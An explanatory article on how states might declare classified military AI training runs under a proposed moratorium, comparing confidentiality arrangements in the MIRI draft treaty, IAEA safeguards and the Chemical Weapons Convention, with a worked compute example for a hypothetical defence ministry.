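# Confidentiality rules for declaring classified AI training runs under a moratorium

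## What a state would declare, and what makes it secret

A moratorium on large AI training runs would be an international agreement that prohibits training above a set amount of computation. A training run is any computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips carry out.

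A moratorium would ban the largest training runs and leave smaller ones legal, so someone would have to check which runs exceed the limit. The usual proposal is that states send declarations, which are formal reports on a training run, a facility or a stock of chips, to a treaty body, the international organisation that receives and checks them. Some of the runs would belong to armed forces and intelligence services, which work under secrecy laws. Confidentiality rules for their declarations are meant to keep the contents from anyone who could use them against the declaring state, but also to stop that state from using secrecy to hide a run above the limit, and these two purposes conflict. Proposals differ mostly over whether the information should be held by the treaty body alone, by all member states or only by the declaring state. A treaty could also exempt classified runs from declaration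 altogether.

No moratorium treaty exists as of early December 2026. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue, but the planned subjects listed in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) are testing practices and a channel for incident alerts, not limits on training. Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that agreement does not address what armed forces may train.

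### Limits and reports in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a moratorium clause by clause. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

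The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is legal if the state reports it in advance and obtains approval. Smaller runs don't have to be reported. Post-training, which means further training of a model after its initial training, has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, because developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download. No treaty could stop people from using those copies, but it could stop large modifications to them.

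Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to that level, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, would reach the lower limit in about a week, and hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. Their draft also lets the head of the treaty body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council, at first just the United States and China, approves it. A run that a ministry had planned as too small to report could therefore become reportable.

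The treaty body must receive the report before the run begins, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Its staff examine the material under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure channel, and a log records who looked at what. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Each must consent in writing before training may start. They may not take data or storage devices off the site. During the run, the treaty body can request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. A state that gives too little access to its data risks a refusal.

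States would list their chips in a separate register covering every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. For each cluster, the register would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would file it within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. A full picture of a training run would therefore require both the report on the run and the register entry for the machines.

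Armed forces are not exempt from the duty to report, which covers runs by the state and by any company or person under its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and one clause allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. That clause changes how inspectors verify the use of the chips, but the state must still report the same information.

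### A defence ministry's run

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry trains a language model with 20 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Some of the text is ordinary public material, and some comes from classified intelligence reports.

A standard rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which gives the other four. So:

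6 × (20 × 10^9) × (4.2 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The training run would use half the prohibited amount of compute and fifty times the reporting threshold, so the ministry may carry it out but must declare it. 512 H100s running at half their rated speed in the common 16-bit number format would finish it in about 23 days.

If the ministry trained the same model on 8.4 trillion tokens instead of 4.2 trillion, the run would come to just over 10^24 FLOP and break the treaty. An outsider looking at the building would see the same machines in both cases, running for 46 days instead of 23. The token count, which determines whether this run is lawful, is in a file that the ministry has good reasons to keep secret.

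The chip register would also miss some runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half speed in an 8-bit format, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that pace, the ministry's run would take about a year. A ministry willing to wait that long could therefore train its model on a cluster just small enough to stay off the register, and the treaty body would learn of the run only if the ministry reported it.

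### What a rival could learn from each field

Under the draft, a rival might well read the declaration. The treaty body must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can do its own verification. If the ministry in the example is American or Chinese, its main competitor gets the file. Scher and colleagues list the risk of verification leaking sensitive information as one of their plan's drawbacks.

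The site's location matters most to someone who might attack it. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and they would have real difficulty below 100. A foreign service might therefore not know the location of a military cluster of 512 chips. The draft also lists cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as last resorts against a state that breaks the agreement, and it counts being easier to disable as an advantage of concentrated chips. A defence ministry will read the register with that in mind. States have accepted something similar before, though. The 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear arms included a classified agreement on the exchange of coordinates and site diagrams.

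A rival learns from the chip entries how much computing power the ministry has and how modern its chips are. Serial numbers could expose the supply route, including any front company that bought the chips in breach of export controls. Fast connections between chips also reveal that the ministry can use the cluster for training, which needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does.

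The dates of a training run show how quickly a state is developing its systems. If a state reports in January a run that will end in February, other states get some warning of a new system before the declaring state's own troops have seen it, and a hacker learns when to attempt an intrusion. Together with the chip count, the dates also show the maximum size of the run.

The FLOP figure reveals the product of parameters and tokens but neither number on its own. A rival who assumed twenty tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, would infer from 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the model had about 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. The ministry's actual model is less than a third of that size and needs far less hardware to run, which matters if it is meant for a ship or a field headquarters. Because of the ceiling on post-training, a lawful run of this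 size must be initial training unless the treaty body has granted an exception, so the figure also indicates that the ministry is building its own model from scratch rather than adapting one it downloaded.

The sensitivity of training code is harder to judge. A cap on computation leaves better methods as the way to get ahead, so training code should become more valuable than it is now. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. On that estimate, a rival that copied a year's worth of improvements could get as much from a permitted run as it would otherwise get from three times the computation. But the draft also restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to approved techniques, so a compliant ministry should have few secret methods to lose. The remaining sensitive details in its code are more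 mundane: how it filters its data, which tasks it rewards the model for, and which other systems the software connects to.

The training data is probably the most damaging field for an intelligence agency to declare. An intercepted message in the data set shows which channel the agency can read, and the other side will switch to another once it knows. Images show how sharp the cameras are. Labels show what analysts can recognise and, by omission, what they cannot. The volume offers a little protection, since 4.2 trillion tokens of text are roughly 17 terabytes and inspectors could only sample them. The MIRI commentary lists classified data among the contents that supervised access and logging are meant to protect.

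A checkpoint is different in kind, because whoever holds one has the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, the ministry's finished model occupies about 40 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A rival could run it, search for inputs that make it fail, and perhaps extract passages it memorised from classified reports. Governments already treat this sort of knowledge as secret. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A state that classifies a model's test scores will almost certainly want to keep the model secret too.

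### Levels of classification

Classified information is information that a state's law restricts to cleared people because disclosure would harm national security. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification based on how much harm an official can reasonably expect from disclosure. The official must be able to identify or describe that harm, and the information must belong to one of eight categories. The ministry's file fits the categories covering military plans and weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of installations.

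Other systems follow the same pattern with different labels. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, has three levels, and NATO has four. A 2007 UN Secretariat bulletin set only two above "unclassified".

| Harm from disclosure | United States | China | NATO | UN Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | *juemi* | COSMIC TOP SECRET | Strictly confidential |
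| Serious | Secret | *jimi* | NATO SECRET | (none) |
| Some damage | Confidential | *mimi* | NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Confidential |
| Disadvantage | (none) | (none) | NATO RESTRICTED | (none) |

The rows match only roughly. *Mimi*, China's lowest level, is the ordinary Chinese word for "secret", so a literal translation would move a document up a row. The two national systems also classify documents by the harm disclosure would do to a state's security, while the UN considers harm to its own work. A treaty body that receives files from dozens of governments would need its own levels and a table of equivalents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has its own levels.

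Besides assigning classification levels, American agencies put especially sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see it. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of them. Information about intelligence sources is usually kept in compartments, and much of the ministry's training data would be too.

Restricted Data is a separate legal category for information on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, and it dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Scher and colleagues explain that such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, even when a private company produces it. If the ministry's data included weapon design reports, this law would apply to that part of the file. The MIRI paper uses the category as a precedent for its own controls on AI research, and its draft treaty forbids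 states to share banned research. If the code in a declaration contained such research, the treaty itself would be a reason to keep that declaration from other members, even if the declaring state was willing to share it.

Under the American order, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the items alone do not. A declaration is such a collection by design. A chip purchase, a power contract and a building permit might each be public, but a page that lists them with a start date and a FLOP figure could qualify as secret. China's revised law also requires government bodies to guard data that becomes a state secret when aggregated. Choosing fields that are individually unclassified therefore does not guarantee that the whole declaration will be unclassified.

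Another provision requires anyone who summarises classified papers to carry their markings forward into the new document. A declaration drawn from Secret files therefore starts out as Secret, even though no one has assessed how much damage disclosing it would do. The order partly addresses this by requiring officials, when only a small portion of a document is classified, to put that portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable and leave the rest open. The ministry might then put the FLOP estimate on an open page and the data in a closed annex.

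The Obama administration's order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. On paper, then, they could not classify an American training run to hide that it broke a treaty the United States had ratified. But the order gives the right to challenge a classification to authorised holders of the information, meaning people who already have lawful access to it. Inspectors from a treaty body would not have that right unless the government had first given them access.

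### Who may open the file

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance may read classified information at their level only if their task requires it. A treaty body could adopt this rule fairly easily. A specialist who tracks serial numbers does not need the training data, and one who reviews code does not need the coordinates of every other site. The MIRI draft already provides for separate divisions on chip tracking, chip use and research controls, which would be natural boundaries for access.

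Originator control, the rule that a recipient may pass information on only with the consent of the state that supplied it, causes more trouble. Scher and colleagues note that the rule is common in intelligence-sharing arrangements, where it can keep shared material even from oversight bodies, and they suggest that the treaty body adapt such practices. Yet their draft obliges the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives. The two provisions are compatible only if ratification counts as consent in advance, in which case every other state gives up control over its declarations for as long as it stays in the agreement.

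The rule also binds the declaring state. Suppose some of the intelligence reports in the ministry's training data came from an ally, and the ministry promised not to pass them on. It cannot show them to inspectors until the ally agrees, even if it wants to comply with the moratorium. In American law, under the executive order, unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information is presumed to damage national security. A duty to declare "all training data" can therefore require a state to hand over material it has no right to share.

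Most of the people who read a state's declaration will be foreign to that state, because a treaty body recruits its staff from many countries. American rules reserve security clearances for US citizens, with narrow exceptions. The US government can release classified material to foreign governments and international organisations, but this takes a separate decision, and the recipient has to protect the material to an American standard. If the treaty body belonged to the UN system, Section 112 of the National Security Act would also apply. Congress added the section in 1996, and it bars the government from giving US intelligence information to the UN and its affiliated organisations unless the President certifies that procedures exist to protect sources and methods, or waives the requirement. The rules for Restricted Data are stricter. The law allows the government to share it with other nations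 and regional defence organisations under special agreements, and a worldwide treaty body is neither. In China, unlawfully providing state secrets to an organisation abroad is a crime, and lawful provision has to follow separate state rules.

Hiring the declaring state's own citizens as inspectors would not solve this problem. The UN Charter forbids Secretariat staff to take instructions from any government, and a treaty body would presumably want the same independence. An American inspector would then read the file on behalf of the organisation, and no American agency would vouch for her need to know, even if she had held a clearance in an earlier job.

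Some of these obstacles are harder to remove than others. Congress has legislated on some aspects of secrecy, but in the United States the general rules on who may classify information, at what level and who may see it come mostly from presidential orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. A president who wanted a moratorium could rewrite those orders to suit it. Restricted Data is governed by statute, so Congress would have to change the law. No American authority can release an ally's intercepts on its own.

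## First view: the treaty body keeps declarations from other states

On this view, the treaty body should act as a neutral custodian that receives the full file, checks it, and tells other states only its conclusion. A rival government wants to know whether the defence ministry's run stayed under the limit. If someone it trusts has checked the ministry's code, training data and computer locations, it doesn't need to see them itself. The MIRI draft instead gives the United States and China everything.

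### Why a custodian

One advantage is that fewer copies of each declaration need protecting. If 50 states each sent their declarations to all the others, every file would end up in 49 foreign capitals, and a spy could pick the one with the worst security. A single custodian would be an obvious target, because one intrusion could expose every member's military runs. But members can agree on its security standards and pay for them together, which they can't do for one another's ministries.

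Who reads a declaration also affects how much a state is willing to write in it. A ministry that expects its main rival to read the file will fight over every field during the negotiations and then fill in each one as vaguely as it dares. It has less reason to do either if only inspectors will read the file. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has had to give assurances about confidentiality. While Iran's parliament was reviewing the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told members of parliament in person that his staff would protect confidential information, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

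A verdict from a neutral body may also be harder to dismiss. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation in just under half of cases (47.4%), compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. The paper gives two possible reasons. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a state accused by a neutral secretariat can't easily dismiss the finding as political. The figures come from a two-day research event and show what states chose, but not whether it worked.

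### What the IAEA may tell other states

The IAEA is the obvious model, since it has held countries' nuclear secrets for more than sixty years. Its checks are called safeguards, and several layers of law govern what it may do with the results.

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute bars the director general and staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency and from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their jobs. The next paragraph of the Statute extends "staff" to include guards. The ban on disclosure is subject to their responsibilities to the IAEA, so an inspector can still report a violation to her superiors. Member states promise in return not to influence the staff.

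The safeguards agreement that the organisation signs with each state sets separate rules for the organisation itself. The early model text, IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), barred it from passing safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. One exception let the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards without asking the states concerned. Countries without nuclear weapons sign the 1972 standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 5 keeps the ban but lets the Board publish a summary of a state's nuclear material only if the states directly concerned agree.

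Paragraph 5 also lets the IAEA give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as the IAEA requires to fulfil its responsibilities. This is a large exception, because the Board consists of governments. The IAEA's Statute reserves ten of its 35 seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the countries best able to exploit a nuclear secret are always on the body that may receive it. An AI treaty body built the same way would include the United States and China, because they are among the states most advanced in AI.

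How much the Board may see depends on the word "necessary", which states interpret differently. Iran set out its reading in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, complained that the director general's reports listed nuclear material in grams and described the construction of Iranian facilities. He wanted less detail and a right to approve publication. Iran had an obvious interest in keeping the Board poorly informed, since Board members were pressing it over its nuclear programme. But a custodian of AI declarations would face the same complaint from any state under suspicion, and would need a rule to decide how much detail a finding requires.

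The third layer is the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. Article 15 obliges the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. It must cover how staff handle confidential information, what their contracts require of them, and what happens after a breach. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically, so governments can set and audit the secrecy rules without seeing the information they protect.

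### Inside the organisation

The Board endorsed such a regime in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement to it. According to Iran's letter to the IAEA, a state may ask under these rules for a document to be marked "safeguards confidential", and the IAEA may not then declassify it without the state's consent. This is a weaker form of originator control, because the state decides whether the document becomes public but does not approve each reader within the IAEA.

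Staff rules fill part of that gap. Employees may not pass unpublished information to any person or government except in the course of their duties or with the director general's authorisation, and this restriction continues after they leave. On departure, they must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents. In its letter, Iran accuses former officials of ignoring these rules and blames the IAEA for leaks over two decades, but it does not dispute the rules.

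An AI treaty body would find the duty on former staff harder to enforce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years. A reviewer who has spent those years reading the training code of a dozen countries would be very attractive to a company or a ministry, because she could remember which methods worked even if she took no documents with her.

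The need-to-know rule in paragraph 5 matters because the organisation is large. More than 900 people from 95 countries work on safeguards, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* by Massimo Aparo, who headed the safeguards department. He describes operations divisions that carry out inspections and technical divisions that support them with analysis. An AI treaty body could divide its work further. The person checking the ministry's FLOP estimate would need the parameter count, the token count and the training logs, but not the text of any intelligence report.

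Computer systems can enforce the same separation. The IAEA finished modernising its safeguards software in May 2018, which included strengthening information security, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). Safeguards data have their own secure computing environment, and that year staff were still preparing to move older measurement databases into it. The IAEA took a long time to bring sixty years of safeguards records under one set of controls, but a new treaty body could start with a separate network and a log of every file opened.

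A state also has some say over which inspectors it admits. Under INFCIRC/153, the director general sends it the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each proposed inspector, and it has 30 days to accept or refuse. The text does not require the state to give a reason. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector instead counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

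This right would let the defence ministry keep a rival's citizens out of its data centre, but it would not stop them from reading the declaration, because neither text gives the state a veto over the analysts at headquarters. Much of the sensitive detail about a nuclear plant is in the building, whereas for a training run it is in the code and logs, which someone could read at a desk in another country. An AI treaty would need to extend the right of refusal to everyone who opens the declaration, and a small treaty body might then run out of qualified readers.

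Some national law already lets an international body's staff read classified material. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies to show authorised IAEA representatives relevant National Security Information, the ordinary category of classified material, once the commission has authorised the disclosure in writing. American secrecy rules require a separate decision to release such material, but that decision can therefore become routine. However, the rule covers nuclear companies and others subject to the commission's security rules, and an intelligence agency protecting an intercepted channel would be much less willing to sign such an authorisation.

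### From a state's report to a published conclusion

Suppose a fuel plant in a country without nuclear weapons receives a shipment of uranium on 10 March. The plant records the weight, isotopic composition and origin of each batch. The national authority turns these records into a report, which it must send to the IAEA by 30 April, thirty days after the end of March. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fills this role and forwards what companies submit, under its rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. So far, only the plant, its supplier, its government and the IAEA's safeguards staff know the details.

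The staff add the shipment to a running account for one "material balance area", a part of the plant where they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Twice a year, they send the government a statement of the account's balance. When the plant takes a physical inventory, the government reports the result within thirty days. The difference between the account and the inventory is the material unaccounted for.

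Inspectors then visit and compare the reports with the plant's own records. They may take measurements and samples, and government officials have the right to accompany them. In 2018, the IAEA's own laboratories analysed all the samples it took to check nuclear accounts, but only 123 of 928 subsamples from environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Partner laboratories analysed the rest, in a network that includes sites in the United States, China and Russia. A neutral custodian may therefore depend on experts in the same states it is meant to keep information from. A dust sample can be sent under a code number, but a specialist who received a page of the ministry's training code might well recognise whose it was.

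At headquarters, analysts compare the plant's figures with their other information on the country. In 2018 their sources included 936 commercial satellite images and member states' reports of 130 unfulfilled enquiries from buyers of nuclear-related products. An AI treaty body could use reports from chip sellers in the same way. Governments can therefore contribute evidence against a suspected country without receiving its file.

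The IAEA then informs the declaring state of its inspection results and its conclusions for each material balance area. Other governments learn less. The Board receives the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which includes data on safeguards activities by state, estimates of inspection costs in each country, and a chapter on difficulties. The 2018 report was marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". According to Iran's letter to the IAEA, more than 1,000 people across all member states can read Board reports through a shared website, GovAtom. A law blog has since posted the 2018 report publicly.

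The secretariat asked the Board to release to the public only a two-page statement with some background and a summary. The statement sorts 182 states into groups and gives one conclusion for each group. It gives no individual results from the 2,195 inspections the IAEA carried out in 2018. The uranium that arrived on 10 March is covered only by a finding that a country's material "remained in peaceful activities".

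Those findings vary in strength. For 70 states, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, because it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 59, it concluded this only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. An AI treaty body would need the same distinction. It could read the ministry's file and conclude that the declared run was lawful, but it would need other evidence to conclude that the ministry had no second, undeclared run.

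A state's case may stop being confidential if inspectors cannot complete their checks, including when the state uses secrecy to block them. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can report a state to all members and to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there was no diversion of nuclear material. The Board does not have to prove that the state diverted material, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

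### The non-sharing clause in the book's draft

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developing superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty published with the book applies the custodian principle to AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares are both from MIRI, and the limits on training in *Article IV* are the same as in the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues, but their draft distributes information quite differently.

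States report to a treaty body called the ISIA, which receives much the same material as it would under the MIRI agreement. It can request both the finished model and earlier checkpoints. But the draft bars the ISIA from sharing information about declared runs unless it determines that one of them violates the treaty. In that case, it must give every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred.

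In ordinary times, this rule is stricter than the IAEA's because it has no exception for a governing board. It is more open after a violation, when the evidence goes to every party. The ISIA's Executive Council can hear appeals from states whose runs face excessive delays. Because a state that appeals can supply the facts about its own run, the council may be able to decide these appeals without a general right to read the files.

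*Article IV* allows disclosure in fewer circumstances than the IAEA's rules do. If a state obstructed the ISIA so effectively that staff could not tell whether its run was lawful, the ISIA could refuse or pause the run, but it could share nothing about it until it had determined that there was a violation. Under INFCIRC/153, being unable to tell would itself be grounds for a report to other governments. Borrowing the phrase "not able to verify" from the nuclear agreement would allow disclosure in such cases, but it would also give suspicious states a way to demand disclosure whenever the evidence was incomplete.

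The clause on checkpoints goes beyond anything in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA takes only small samples, and the plant keeps its uranium. A thief who broke into the ISIA's store of checkpoints could take the AI models themselves as well as the records about them. Confidentiality rules written for nuclear accounts offer little guidance on storing checkpoints. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes how states can already keep the most sensitive design documents for nuclear plants in the country under seal, rather than handing them over. This arrangement points towards a different view of who should be the custodian.

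### The ministry's run under this clause

The ministry would send the ISIA its code and its estimate of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. ISIA staff would be supervised while they looked at the intelligence reports in the training data. If they raised no objection and asked for no more time, the ministry could start after 30 days, which is a week longer than the run itself would take. Its rivals would learn nothing about the run, and perhaps not even that it existed. At the end of the year, the ISIA might announce that no declared run had exceeded the limit. It would have to be careful with statistics, because rivals could identify the ministry from a table showing one military run in a country that had never declared any before.

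Now suppose the ministry trained on 8.4 trillion tokens, which puts the run less than one per cent over the limit. The ISIA finds out and must give all parties enough information to judge the case.

The chips and the dates alone would not show how much computation the run used. At full rated speed, 512 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 46 days, but at a quarter of that speed they would perform 5 × 10^23, which is lawful. The ISIA would also have to release the parameter count, the token count and enough of the logs to support them. It could still withhold the location, most of the code and the intelligence reports. If the run had been ten times over the limit, rougher evidence might be enough. Violations close to the limit require the most disclosure and are also the most likely to be honest mistakes.

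The threat of exposure gives a state a reason to stay well below the limit. But the ISIA could be wrong, and it can't take back a token count once it has sent it to every party. *Article IV* provides for appeals against delays but not against a finding of violation. A treaty could adopt the IAEA's practice of hearing the accused state first, and have a second team repeat the calculation before the ISIA shares anything with other states.

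### Trusting a verdict without its grounds

The main objection to a custodian is that states have to accept a verdict whose grounds they can't see. The book's draft lets them check only findings of guilt. If the ministry deceives the inspectors, or a government bribes or threatens them, the ISIA announces no violation and other states can't see the file. There may also be no finding at all, because under the 30-day rule a run would be approved even if an overloaded office never opened the declaration.

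How serious this is depends partly on how much damage one missed run could do. A government that shares the book's view of the danger has the most reason to want a moratorium, and also the most reason to reject a clearance it can't check. A government that expects a violation to bring only a moderate military advantage might tolerate an occasional mistake.

The IAEA's record doesn't settle the matter, because the great powers have never relied on it to check one another's arsenals. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA covers declared material in selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Military work elsewhere is also largely outside its remit. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors to check each other's missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues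 found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A moratorium would be multilateral in form, but much of it would depend on whether the United States and China believed each other.

Supporters of a custodian can answer that seeing the file would help a rival less than it seems. A foreign analyst could check the arithmetic in the ministry's declaration and look for contradictions, but could not tell from the document whether the machines processed 4.2 trillion tokens or 8.4 trillion. Checking the number takes people or instruments at the site. Unless the rival sends its own inspectors, it has to trust someone else's, whether or not it reads the declaration.

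They can also point out that governments can test a custodian without opening its files. The IAEA checks the quality of its network laboratories' results by having them analyse comparison samples. An AI treaty body could give its reviewers invented declarations, some with hidden violations, and tell members how many of the violations they caught. Mixed teams would make bribery harder, since a false clearance would need the cooperation of inspectors from several countries. Even so, these measures could not prove that the staff had judged a particular run correctly.

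States would also keep their own intelligence services. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that an AI treaty leave national monitoring by satellite and other means unobstructed. This would be new for a multilateral treaty, since all ten clauses in their data that protect such monitoring come from bilateral ones. A rival that saw a large data centre drawing power for months could then ask the treaty body to look again. This works best for large sites, and the ministry's 512 chips might never appear in satellite images, which would leave the rival with little besides the treaty body's assurance.

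## Second view: member states see one another's declarations

A government that won't accept the treaty body's findings without being able to check them may ask to read its rivals' declarations itself. The treaty body would still collect declarations and inspect sites, but it would also share the declarations with other member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has worked this way since 1997 and now has 193 members. Under the START treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged confidential data about their nuclear forces directly. The MIRI draft would send every declaration to only two governments, those of the United States and China.

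### What a government gains from reading the file

Governments know things that they won't tell a treaty body. Suppose a rival's intelligence service has an informant at a shipping company, who reports that the defence ministry took delivery of 1,024 H100s, while the ministry has declared only 512. With twice the chips, its 23-day run would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit instead of half of it. A custodian would see nothing wrong with the declaration. The rival could warn the custodian, but if only a few people knew about the delivery, the warning might expose the informant. A rival that can read the declaration will find the discrepancy itself, and can then look for evidence it can show inspectors without exposing the informant, such as a power contract. A ministry considering a false declaration would also have to guess what its rivals already knew.

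Scher and colleagues expect most of the secret evidence to come from states. They think giving the treaty body an intelligence service good enough to reassure its members would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch one another. They believe the United States and China will require verification based on their own analysis, and they value the redundancy of parallel checks. The draft requires written consent for a rival's run, and neither government is likely to give it without examining the run first.

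A government can check another state's declaration only by comparing it with evidence of its own, so most of the benefit of seeing declarations would go to the few states with large intelligence services. A small state with no satellites and few informants might learn little more from a declaration than from the treaty body's verdict on it.

### The Confidentiality Annex

Greco (1991) wrote *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the CWC. The paper reported a widely shared belief that the treaty could carry the highest risk of losing confidential information ever encountered in arms control. Chemical companies feared losing trade secrets, and governments feared losing military secrets. Some US officials had begun to favour a limited right to refuse inspections. Greco also warned that confidentiality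 rules that are too strict can hide the information that gives states confidence in a treaty.

The negotiators put their answer in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Convention and binds every member. It begins by allowing the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time. The OPCW's agreements with states must specify that information as precisely as possible. An AI treaty body under the same rule would have to explain why it needed all of the ministry's training data and not, for example, a sample.

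The state that supplied information can designate it as confidential. The Director-General can also do so if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the mechanisms for implementing the Convention. This power protects a state that forgets to designate something itself. The Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which puts the annex into practice, requires the Director-General to weigh the possible damage, and any selective advantage to whoever obtains the information, against the needs of verification and the benefits of making it public.

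The OPCW gives its staff access to confidential files on a need-to-know basis. Each post's formal description specifies what access it carries, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to read a file. For the most sensitive files, a senior official must grant access in writing, case by case. The OPCW also records who opens each confidential file and when.

Staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows. They do this with codes. For the ministry's declaration, a code number would replace the data centre's name, so a thief who took one page might not know where the machines were. The code would give less protection if the page also mentioned 512 chips and the country had only one military cluster of that size.

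The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. This partly fills a gap in nuclear safeguards, which let a state object to inspectors but not to analysts at headquarters. However, the annex does not let the state veto the clearance. The ministry's whole training run takes less than 30 days, so an AI treaty body would have to clear its reviewers before it knew which runs they would read about.

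The annex sets no time limit on the staff's duty not to disclose confidential information, but the secrecy agreements they sign cover only their employment and the five years after it. Five years may be enough for training code. If methods kept improving threefold each year, five-year-old methods would need 243 times as much computation as current ones, though a moratorium that slowed research would keep old code valuable for longer. But an intelligence source named in the training data could still be working, and in danger, after twenty years.

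### Why rivals still receive the declarations

These restrictions apply to the organisation's staff. Paragraph 2(b) of the annex requires the OPCW to routinely give member states the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. The data include each state's initial and annual declarations on its chemical weapons, former production plants and relevant industry. If a state has chemical weapons, its initial declaration gives the location and contents of its stockpiles.

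India declared such a stockpile in 1997, and Pakistan joined the Convention the same year. Under paragraph 2(b), Pakistan was entitled to India's declaration.

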